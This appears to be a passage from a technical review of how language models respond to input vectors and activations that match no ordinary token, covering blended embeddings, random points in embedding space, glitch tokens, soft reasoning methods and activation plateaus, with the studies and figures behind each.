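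Scaling an embedding does affect a transformer's output, because the residual stream itself is not rescaled between blocks. If the embedding e at one position is multiplied by a large number α, each block's update still has a maximum size, because the block works on normalised vectors. After the last layer, the stream at that position holds αe plus a sum of updates of limited size. The model normalises this final vector before computing the token scores (Farid 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). As α grows, the updates matter less and less, and the scores approach those the model would give if it had no layers and applied the unembedding matrix to e alone. Other positions can still attend to the enlarged word, but the information they get is increasingly that of the word without its context.

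So the token scores cannot grow without limit, and scaling up a vector cannot by itself push the model's confidence to 1. The model can still be confidently wrong on a strange input, because ordinary text already produces confidences of 0.99 and a vector pointing in a new direction might too.

Even for networks without normalisation, the theorem is poor support for the premise that behaviour away from the data is arbitrary. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output of a ReLU network quickly becomes a straight line along any direction away from the origin, which is very regular behaviour. Architecture has a large influence on what happens far from the data, and Hein and colleagues describe a network with a different regularity. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all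 of these points, every score is close to zero, so the network gives each class nearly the same probability.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang and colleagues (2024) found that networks' predictions moved towards a constant answer as the test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, which is nearly the opposite of rising confidence. This constant is the answer that minimises average training error when given for every input. They trained the networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches in place of photographs.

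The constant depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The pattern held for all three losses they tried. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the constant is the frequency of each class. With squared error, it is the average target. With the third loss, the network predicts both a value and a margin of error for it, and the best constant is the average value with a wide margin. The predicted margins widened on strange inputs, which rules out the simpler explanation that all the network's outputs shrink towards zero.

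In the proposed mechanism, the signal from a strange input shrinks as it passes through the network, until the output comes mainly from the network's biases. A *bias* is a constant vector that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. After training, the matrix responds strongly to a few directions, and the activations from familiar inputs lie mostly along them. Activations from strange inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and the reduction compounds with depth. If each of three layers passes on 30 per cent as much signal for a strange input as for a familiar one, the final signal is less than 3 per cent of what a familiar input would produce. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, and the result was close to the best constant.

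This shrinkage appeared in small image classifiers and in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It also appeared in small networks with layer normalisation, though the mathematical analysis covers only ReLU networks without it. It is less clear whether large language models behave this way. Normalisation restores a shrunken activation to full size before the next block, so the signal could fade only inside the blocks, and the stream would still carry the strange vector.

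Many language models also have few explicit biases, but they seem to learn substitutes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activation values are vastly larger than the rest, stay nearly constant whatever the input, and function as biases. In Llama 2 7B, they occur at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Other positions attend heavily to these tokens and receive almost the same vector from them each time. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the large values disappear when GPT-2 is trained with an explicit bias in its attention blocks. A language model therefore has constant terms that could dominate when the input contributes little, but these findings do not show that those terms produce a good default answer.

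There is little direct evidence from text. One of the datasets consisted of Amazon reviews, which a small transformer called DistilBERT classified, and the shifted test set came from different reviewers. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that DistilBERT got wrong. That choice probably accounts for part of the result, since classifiers tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and less certain predictions tend to lie closer to the class frequencies. All of the reviews were also ordinary English, so none was off-manifold.

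Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits with an adversarial method that adjusts each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The altered images were more out-of-distribution than the originals, yet the predictions were further from the constant answer and the features were larger. This is likely because the method finds inputs that align with the weight matrices, which would prevent the shrinkage. The same may apply to adversarial strings, which a search program chooses for their effect on a language model.

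The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. If so, it was still responding to information in the input, though misleading information.

These findings do not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, and most of the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied changed an image's content rather than multiplying all its values by a large number. Rocha and colleagues add that normalisation and high-dimensional inputs favour the constant answer. They also mention the softmax, but it cannot explain the difference, because the networks in the theorem have one too.

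A forum post, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, suggests dividing the cases into three. A model may be unable to extract any information from an input and fall back on its baseline behaviour. It may extract familiar features at extreme values, or in combinations not seen in training, and continue much as it would for the closest familiar inputs. Other inputs, such as those found by adversarial search, may produce behaviour that fits neither pattern. The post offers no experiments, but the examples above fit its categories fairly well. Even if the categories are wrong, "arbitrary" poorly describes how networks behave away from their training data.

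### Blind guesses in language models

Some of the same researchers later looked for a similar default in a language model, Llama 2 7B. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the model after fine-tuning, a second round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. Some of these examples ask about things the model never learned in its original training. The model has no good way to find the right answers, but it can reduce its average error by learning which kinds of answer go with unfamiliar questions. The researchers called such an answer a "blind guess" and proposed that the model makes the same guess when a user asks something unfamiliar.

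They tested this on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the two versions, so they must have determined the default.

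In a test with trivia questions, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random. It gave that answer about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. The default therefore depends on which training examples have the cautious answer, as well as on how many do.

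Rewards had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own answers. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0.

This extends the earlier finding to a model that generates text, except that the default guess reflects the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples instead of the training data as a whole. But a question about an obscure person is still grammatical English, and is unfamiliar because the model knows little about the person. The experiments do not show that a vector matching no word would trigger the same guess.

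### How generation returns to ordinary tokens

Even if a strange vector had an arbitrary effect inside a language model, collapse or chaos would not necessarily follow. People who expect them usually argue that errors accumulate. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument, if each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a passage of 100 tokens is entirely correct only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If every error also makes the next one more likely, a bad start should ruin everything after it. The paper disputes this because models write several coherent pages and often correct themselves, which does not fit a constant rate of independent errors.

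Two features of generation make a breakdown less likely. The output layer still produces a token from the vocabulary, whatever happened inside the model, and that token enters the context with its ordinary embedding. Suppose an experimenter replaces one word of a prompt with a meaningless vector. After the model generates 100 tokens, the context contains that vector, the rest of the prompt, and 100 normal embeddings. The model can then base its next prediction mostly on the kind of input it was trained on.

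Every later position can still attend to the strange vector, though, so a new token can have a normal embedding but an abnormal activation a few layers later. Steering the model at every step also prevents it from fully returning to normal activations, because it shifts each new activation in the same way. The protection is greatest when only one position is disturbed, and it depends on the first few generated tokens being sensible enough for the model to continue from.

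There is some early evidence that models can recover in this way. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it several kinds of opening text. It wrote fairly good continuations after real text with the words shuffled, and its continuations kept some basic language structure even after words chosen at random. Still, continuations of real openings scored about 6 per cent higher on a standard quality measure than continuations of shuffled ones when the opening had 20 words, and about 10 per cent higher when it had 60. Replacing real openings with the model's own text made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that small errors steadily accumulate. These inputs were unusual sequences of words, but their embeddings were normal.

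Collapse and chaos do occur when a system feeds its output back without choosing a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average generally matches no token's embedding. Each new average replaced the previous one at the same position after a fixed prompt. The system either settled into a repeating loop or became chaotic by the Lyapunov test, depending on the amount of steering and on the *temperature*, which divides the token scores before the softmax. In one detailed scan of a small Qwen model, 30 per cent of the settings were chaotic.

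This is suggestive, but the system differs from normal generation in more than the averaging. It also lacks a growing context, a difference Jones notes, so the model cannot build on what it wrote earlier. At temperatures near zero it almost always selects a single token, and a sequence in which each token fully determines the next must eventually repeat, because the vocabulary is finite.

The return to ordinary tokens can also make collapse worse. Once a phrase has occurred several times in the context, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Farid measured the gap between the score of the token that continues a loop and the score of its best competitor. The gap grew as the loop went on and then levelled off. If only those two tokens mattered and the gap were 5, the chance of leaving the loop at each step would be 0.7 per cent at temperature 1 and 0.005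 per cent at temperature 0.5. A higher temperature makes it easier to leave the loop, but too high a temperature produces incoherent text. Farid found coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts at no temperature. A strange vector that starts a loop could therefore do lasting damage even though every generated token is ordinary.

### Why a default output would be fluent

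*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the more uncertain a language model is about the next token (the more evenly it spreads its probabilities), the closer those probabilities tend to be to the token frequencies of its training text. Sampling from those frequencies at every step would produce incoherent text, but a model that can no longer use the user's request can still use its own earlier output.

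Let x be the request and y = (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) the whole response. The best guess about y without seeing x is the average over all the requests in the training data:

P(y) = Σ_x P(x) P(y | x)

This can be written as a product of one-token predictions:

P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

A language model sampling from P(y) draws a first token that often begins a response, then a second that often follows the first, and so on. The result is a complete response that would have suited some request, so it reads as fluently as any other. The answer is constant in the sense that the probabilities of whole responses do not depend on x, though the responses themselves vary between samples.

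Transformers can learn defaults for new tokens that use the rest of the context. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token had its own probabilities for what comes next. In one type of sequence, these probabilities were variations on a shared pattern. When a token first appeared, the model had not yet seen what followed it, but it could infer the shared pattern from the other tokens. Its predictions were within 0.015 bits of the best possible predictor's. When the tokens shared no pattern, the model spread its probability almost evenly. Both types of sequence were familiar to the model, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a default, but not that an off-manifold vector would trigger it.

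The default outputs of real chatbots are probably easy to recognise. Kwon and Zou gave 16 models short prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks, and left out the usual chat formatting. Most of the output was coherent, and its subject depended on the model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27 per cent of the time and mathematics 25 per cent, while the Llama models wrote literary text more often than the others did. When the researchers restored the chat formatting, the models often asked users what they wanted. The prompts were natural text, so the experiment shows what a model writes when it has almost no information about what to write, whatever the reason.

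Such outputs provide a baseline for experiments with off-manifold inputs. If a model responds to a meaningless vector with the same topics and questions that it produces for a nearly empty prompt, it is probably giving a default output. Some baseline outputs were also degenerate by Kwon and Zou's definition, including 1.9 per cent of DeepSeek's and 10.3 per cent of Qwen's. Loops in 5 per cent of a Qwen model's responses to a meaningless vector would therefore not be evidence of damage under the same settings.

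## Input vectors that correspond to no word

The most direct test of the intuition is to replace one word's embedding in a question with a vector that matches no token's embedding. If the intuition is right, this should ruin the answer.

### Blends of two words

Marro and colleagues ran this test on six open models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They moved in small steps along the straight line from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and recorded the next-token probabilities at each step. When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was a fruit, it answered "yes" along the whole line. When they asked whether it was red, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". They also asked the models to repeat the blended word, in case it lay close to some third word, but the models produced only tokens related to apples and bananas.

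The answer to the fruit question could be a correction, since both real words would get a "yes", or a default output, if the model tends to say "yes" when it can't interpret the question. The answers about redness are an informative response, because they depend on where the vector lies. With a blend of "cats" and "dogs", the model also answered that it was an animal everywhere on the line, but its answer about whether it meowed depended on the position.

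When asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral (and to some extent Gemma 2) answered "green" near the middle of the line, although neither apples nor bananas are usually green. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two with a colour of its own.

There may be a simpler explanation, which uses a formula from Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. Suppose that blending two words A and B at the input, with weight w on A, blends the model's final activations in the same proportion. The token scores are then also blended in that proportion, and the softmax turns them into

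q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1−w)

where q_A and q_B are the probabilities the model gives with each word alone. This is a geometric average, which favours answers that are fairly likely for both words. With invented numbers for the fruit, and equal weights:

| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Green | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
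| Yellow | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Green ranks second among the model's answers for each fruit but first for the blend. To output "green", the model would only need to have learned that both fruits are sometimes green, without any concept of an apple-banana.

Real models blend activations less neatly than this, and Backour found that larger models do it worse. Backour took 1,000 questions with two opposite answers, such as whether something is hot or cold, and inserted blends of words like "lava" and "fridge", then measured how far the final activation moved from one pure word's activation towards the other's. A score of 1 means the activation moved in proportion to the blend, and 0 means it jumped from one word's activation to the other's at the halfway point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 0.63 for the model with 0.8 billion weights to 0.13 for the one with 27 billion.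 In Gemma 4 models, it fell from 0.48 to 0.16 as size increased. Models with the same design but random weights scored between 0.57 and 0.82, so training accounts for much of the jump.

Blends of three words gave an even more lopsided result. One was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the predicted colour was 99.5 per cent red. The model responds as if the vector were its largest ingredient, which makes this a correction. The smooth changes that Marro and colleagues saw may therefore be typical of smaller and older models. The two studies also measured different things, because Backour compared only the two expected answers in the two-word questions and would have missed a third answer like "green".

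### Fractions of a word

Marro and colleagues also gave tokens a fractional *duration*. A normal token has a duration of 1. To shorten it, they multiplied its weight in every attention average by the duration d_j, so that

a_ij ∝ d_j · exp(s_ij)

where s_ij is the usual attention score, and they moved the positions of the tokens closer together to match. The embeddings in this experiment are all normal. The strangeness enters through the attention blocks, and so through the activations.

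In one prompt, the researchers asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions. As they shortened the duration of the four tokens, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. They had expected the answer either to stay the same, since there were still four tokens, or to become nonsense, since the model had never seen a fraction of a token.

They repeated this with 200 counting tasks. If models simply counted tokens, each task would have one answer whatever the duration. On average, the models gave 190 per cent more distinct answers than that, ranging from 85 per cent more for Mistral to 260 per cent more for Llama 2. Excluding impossible answers, such as five when the word appears four times, the average was 170 per cent more. But the prompts asked for a single digit and the researchers compared only the probabilities of numbers, so this measure could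 not have detected nonsense.

The arithmetic of attention helps explain the result. Four identical tokens with duration 0.5 get the same total weight as two with duration 1. Apart from the positions, the first attention block therefore computes the same average for the rest of the prompt as it would for "apple apple", so "2" is the natural answer. Any single answer looks like a correction towards a shorter list, but the series of answers is informative because it follows the duration.

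Sums showed a similar effect. Shortening the "13" in "24 + 13" changed Llama 2's prediction for the first digit from 3, as in 37, to 2, as if the model were adding a one-digit number. Across the models, digits that fit this one-digit reading became more likely than the correct digit at some duration in 88 per cent of usable cases. The figure was only 29 per cent for Llama 3, which encodes a two-digit number as one token and so has no separate digits to run together.

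### Random points in GPT-J's embedding space

Blends lie between words in the model's vocabulary, but most of the embedding space is far from any word. The best-known exploration of this region is a series of blog posts about GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) inserted random vectors into the prompt "A typical definition of '...' is" and collected the model's completions at temperature zero, where the model always outputs the most probable token.

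The posts organise the results by distance from the *centroid*, the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. More than 95 per cent of the embeddings are at a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 from it.

| Distance from centroid | What GPT-J's definitions were about |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | People who belong to groups or organisations |
| About 1 | Mostly the same, plus authority, states of being and the ability to do something |
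| 2 to 200 | Also small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, animals, plants and materials |
| Above 500 | People in a group with some common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where real tokens lie. Nearly all of them were grammatical, though some had strangely specific themes, such as the British royal family and membership of particular churches.

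A sequel, *Mapping the semantic void II*, followed straight lines from the centroid through the embeddings of real tokens. The embedding of " broccoli" lies at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, but GPT-J described a vegetable or a plant at every distance from about 0.53 to about 145. Within that range, it treated the vector as the word in the same direction. Farther out, it defined the vector as a member of a group, and closer in, as a member of the British royal family.

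Lines between two tokens mostly had a sharp boundary near the middle, as in Backour's experiments. There were a few exceptions, including two points whose definitions combined both words. One between " Laos" and " trumpet" was defined as an instrument of the trumpet family in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and one between " purple" and " trumpet" as a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple.

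The same blogger later repeated the random-point experiment on fifteen other open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM series. Nearly all of them often gave definitions about group membership, and ten of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, defined at least one vector as a person outside the Church of England. In both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models, definitions did break down into nonsense and stray symbols, as the intuition predicts, but only at very large distances.

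### Explaining the definitions

Some of what looked remarkable about GPT-J follows from high-dimensional geometry. The first post described the token embeddings as lying where two hollow shells meet, one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the centroid. Commenters replied that any cloud of random points in thousands of dimensions would look like this. Random directions in such a space are almost at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the distances. The centroid is 1.72 from the origin and a typical embedding is 1 from the centroid, so the embedding should be √(1.72² + 1²) ≈ 1.99 from the origin. Two embeddings should be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the measured average was 1.42. mwatkins accepted the point. The geometry explains the shells but not why the model's outputs refer to groups.

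Normalisation explains part of how the definitions change with distance. A point at distance r from the centroid c, in direction u, is c + ru. At r = 100, c adds less than 2 per cent to the vector's length, so normalisation gives the first block almost the same input at distance 100 as at 1,000. This is consistent with broccoli persisting as the distance grows. But the blocks' updates still become smaller relative to the vector as it gets longer.

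One proposal is that an early attention head normally adds a component to the word's activation that marks it as the word to define, and a later head detects that mark. If the embedding is enormous, the next normalisation shrinks the mark to almost nothing, and the later head detects no word to define. That would explain why very long vectors and vectors at the centroid get similar vague definitions, but nobody seems to have tested it by looking inside the model. GPT-2 and Pythia also normalise their activations and still produced garbage, so normalisation does not guarantee coherent output.

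The strongest evidence for a default output is GPT-J's reply when asked to define the empty string, with nothing between the quotation marks: "A person who is a member of a group." This prompt contains no strange vector and is close to the blank control that a test for default output needs. mwatkins saw the reply as evidence against the normalisation explanation, but I think that explanation is compatible with a default output. Normalisation may explain why the model fails to identify the word, and the default explains what it writes afterwards.

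Two other findings support this. In a sample of 1,000 random points at the same distance from the centroid as real tokens, about 94 per cent of the definitions fell into four vague themes: membership, ability, making something and being in some state. An uninformative direction is therefore enough to produce the effect, even without an unusual length. The default also depended on the rest of the prompt, as it should if the model is predicting the definition from context. When mwatkins changed the opening to "According to the dictionary", about 90 per cent of definitions close to the centroid became "'to be' or 'to become'".

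Temperature zero, at which the model always chooses the most likely next token, probably accounts for much of the strange detail. The most likely start for a definition is a bland phrase such as "a person who is not a member of the", and a church or a party is a natural continuation. If "Church" has a probability of 30 per cent and every alternative has less, the model writes "Church" every time. A sequence of reasonable choices can therefore produce a bizarre definition. But temperature zero cannot explain all of it, because GPT-4's base model also defined the empty string as small round objects and non-members of religions at higher temperatures.

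The varied outputs at distances of 5 to 10 remain the hardest to classify. Adding random noise of length 0.1 to a vector usually left its definition unchanged, while more noise gradually replaced it. The output therefore depends on the vector in an orderly way, which makes it a weak kind of informative response. One commenter suggested that these distances are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander", but there is no direct evidence for this.

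### Real tokens that the model barely knows

*Glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that make a model behave abnormally, cause more trouble than the blends, even though their vectors do belong to a token. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), they arise when a token occurs too rarely in the training text for its embedding to become stable. The embedding of a token that hardly ever appears stays close to its random starting value. Tokens can be this rare because developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, sometimes using different text.

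The early examples, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", were found among the tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary that lie unusually close to the centroid. GPT-J, several GPT-3 models and the first ChatGPT often could not repeat them when asked. When mwatkins asked GPT-3 to define them, its answers resembled GPT-J's definitions of random points. For example, GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as someone who is not a member of the dominant culture. Typing these tokens as ordinary text probably produces the same default output as the random points.

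The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports involving GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including one of an endless loop of repeated tokens. They also tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 12 and 20 per cent of tokens failed at least one task. This is a much broader definition of the problem than the original one, since a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters. Of the tokens that failed, 15 to 29 per cent failed only the counting task.

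In one of their examples, a glitch token reduces fidelity without affecting coherence. "Fort Awesome" is connected with a library of icons for websites. A model described the icon library when given "fort awesome" as two words, but described a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", a single glitch token. The second answer reads well and would mislead anyone who didn't already know the name. The model seems to have corrected the token to the wrong meaning.

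In a further test on five models, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens per model and used them in questions, copying tasks and computer code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71 per cent of the tokens, and their average accuracy was 45 per cent. The researchers then replaced each glitch token with a sequence of non-glitch tokens that spells the same text. The replacement repaired 85 per cent of the glitch tokens on the original three tests and raised accuracy on the practical tasks to 68 per cent. Since the text was identical, much of the problem must come from the token's vector, or from how the model learned to use it, and not from the string.

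Having an entry in the vocabulary matters less than having appeared often enough in training. The midpoint between "apples" and "bananas" belongs to no token, but the model has learned what to do with the vectors on both sides of it. It has had little chance to learn what to do with a token it has hardly ever seen.

### Vectors found by training

Engineers sometimes deliberately use input vectors that match no word. A *soft prompt* is a short series of vectors placed before the user's text. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model performs a task well, while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting vectors need not lie near any token's embedding. Because training selects the vectors for their effect, a successful soft prompt proves only that some off-manifold points in embedding space are useful, not that a typical one is.

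Models can also learn to produce such vectors. A method called Coconut feeds the model's final activation at one step back in as the next input embedding, so the model can reason for several steps without choosing a token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether these vectors matter, using a puzzle that requires following a chain of made-up facts such as "Every dax is a wug".

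A GPT-2 model fine-tuned with this method solved 99.0 per cent of the puzzles both with the vectors and without them, so it had learned to answer directly from the question. A two-layer model trained from scratch with the method on a simpler version of the puzzle solved 94.5 per cent with the vectors but only 13.8 per cent without them. A model can therefore learn to store essential information in vectors that match no word, but coherent or correct output after such vectors does not show that the model used them.

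### Reasoning with mixed embeddings

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, changed what these models receive during those steps. Soft Thinking feeds back the same kind of probability-weighted average as Jones's experiments, but only over the likeliest tokens, and it adds each average to the context instead of replacing the last one:

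e_next = Σ_k p_k e_k

The model returns to ordinary tokens for the final answer. It is not retrained, so it has to handle hundreds or thousands of consecutive blended vectors that were not in its training.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Vector fed back during reasoning | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
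|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with an early stop | 83% | 11,445 |
| Weighted average, no early stop | 73% | 12,991 |
| Plain average of the top five tokens | 7% | 30,802 |
| Previous final activation | 0% | 32,768 |

The early stop ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for many steps in a row. Without it, some runs repeated themselves until they reached the limit. Runs that fed back the final activation always reached the limit and never produced a correct answer. Coconut uses the same kind of vector, but the model here had not been trained to read it. These runs are the clearest failures in this section. Unlike in the fruit experiments, the program supplies another strange vector at every step, so the model has no ordinary tokens of its own to help it recover.

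The model may fail on the plain average because wrong words make up most of the blend, rather than because the vector lies between words. At most steps a reasoning model is nearly certain of the next token, so the other four in the top five are poor choices, but equal weights give them 80 per cent of the blend. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) notes that models cannot interpret all blends of embeddings equally well.

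Normal reasoning scored 77 per cent on the same problems, so the best version of Soft Thinking looks like an improvement. But Zhang and colleagues reported results for the best settings they tried, and there were only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by over 3 percentage points. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on eight benchmarks in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* and found it generally did worse than normal sampling. Average accuracy fell from 82.4 to 80.1 per cent for QwQ-32B and from 78.5 to 72.1 per cent for a model from DeepSeek.

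They also found why the blends do so little harm. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after the blend with its predictions after the first and second most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the blend was nearly identical to the one after the top token, and usually very different from the one after the second. When they set the weights by hand to 60 and 40 per cent, traces of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the first word dominated, a correction like the one in Backour's tests.

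Most of these vectors are also close to the vector of a single real token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how mixed the blends were in QwQ-32B, using entropy, which is zero when a single token has all the weight. The average was 0.18, about the same as for a blend of two tokens with weights of 95 and 5 per cent. Soft Thinking is therefore good evidence that models tolerate long runs of vectors close to real tokens, with an occasional more even mixture, but much weaker evidence about vectors far from any token.

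Even if every layer handled blends perfectly, repeated feedback would still distort them. Backour analysed a simplified case with two candidate tokens, A and B. Let u be the weight on A minus the weight on B, and let L measure how differently the model ranks the next candidates after A than after B. If neither candidate has an overall advantage, one step changes u to

u_next = tanh(L·u / 2)

If L is above 2, small differences grow. With L = 4, a blend of 55 and 45 per cent becomes about 97 and 3 per cent after five steps. If L is below 2, every blend drifts towards 50–50. L was mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5-4B and a small Gemma 4 model, so a slight preference for one token tends to become a strong one.

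Later methods restore some of the discarded randomness. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that Soft Thinking always produces the same blend in the same context, which limits the reasoning paths it can explore. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the blend weights and reported better results than plain Soft Thinking or normal reasoning. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) samples a token as usual, then blends it with the rest of the distribution. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on noisy blends, which worked best when the trained models then reasoned in ordinary tokens.

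## Why small disturbances to internal activations change little

In most of the experiments on blended embeddings, the model's response switched suddenly from one word to the other near the middle of the blend. Much the same happens when researchers mix or disturb activations inside the model. They use the term *activation plateau* for the region around an activation where a disturbance barely changes the output.

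Disturbed activations are almost always off the manifold of natural activations. On a plateau, the model responds to a disturbed activation almost as it does to the natural one beside it, so it effectively corrects the disturbance. These experiments compare each response with the model's response to a nearby natural input, which many of the tests with strange embeddings did not do. But most of them disturb a single position and measure only the model's next prediction, not a whole generated passage.

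### Moving one activation towards another

The basic experiment uses two prompts that differ only in their last token. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) used the pair "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most likely next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second.

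They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt. Then they ran the first prompt again, replaced that activation with a mixture of the two, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The mixture was (1 − α)a + αb, where a and b are the recorded activations and α rose from 0 to 1 in 50 steps.

A convenient measure of how far the output has moved is the relative distance

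d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

where x is the output for the mixture, A and B are the outputs for the two original prompts, and the bars stand for length. The output can be the list of token scores or the activation after the last layer. The value of d is 0 when the output matches the first prompt's and 1 when it matches the second's. If every layer were linear, d would simply equal α. On a plateau it lags behind. For example, if the output at α = 0.3 is 2 units from A and 38 units from B, d is only 0.05. Janiak and colleagues used a similar measure, the distance from A divided by the distance between A and B.

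In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the curve for "very" and "in" was flat at first, rose steeply, then flattened again. The gap between the scores of "quiet" and "a" changed in much the same way, so the steep rise was a switch from one prediction to the other.

Other pairs showed no plateau. The curve was close to a straight line between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both activations are in the same *stable region*, their name for an area within which the output changes little. The straight line is compatible with this because the measure is relative, so it shows how the change is spread along the path, and the total change may be small.

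The researchers chose these six pairs by hand, three with similar meanings and three with different ones. A larger analysis supported the link with meaning, but the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the bigger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models predict more precisely even for very similar prompts, which would put a boundary between "mist" and "dust" too.

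### Real activations and random ones

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) first reported plateaus in language models in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Heimersheim took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions while keeping their norm constant. The effect on the next-token probabilities was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

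A rotation of 40 degrees moves the activation by 68 per cent of its own length (2 sin 20°). *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations at that layer typically have a length of about 56, so the rotation moves the activation about 38 units. The average distance it reports between the activations of two unrelated prompts is about 40. A random disturbance can therefore move an activation almost as far as the distance to another prompt's activation and still have little effect, because of the direction of the move.

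Heimersheim repeated the test from artificial starting points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the output began to change immediately. This suggests that plateaus surround the activations that text produces, but are much weaker or absent around points that share only their mean and covariance. Giglemiani and colleagues found that plateaus are also weaker around activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder directions. Plateaus therefore offer limited protection, because a point that starts off-manifold may not have one.

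The evidence that the model is more sensitive to meaningful directions is weaker than it first appeared. Moving a real activation towards another real activation seemed to change the output sooner than moving it towards a random point, but Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from one activation to another includes the negative of the starting activation, so moving halfway removes half of the original. The change in output may be mostly due to this loss.

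Later experiments replaced these directions with differences between two activations, neither of which was the starting point, and averaged the effects over about 2 million tokens. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random points with matching statistics. Both had more effect than directions chosen without regard to how activations vary. Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result about sensitive directions. The plateaus still appeared in the new experiments, where the curves began with a flat stretch.

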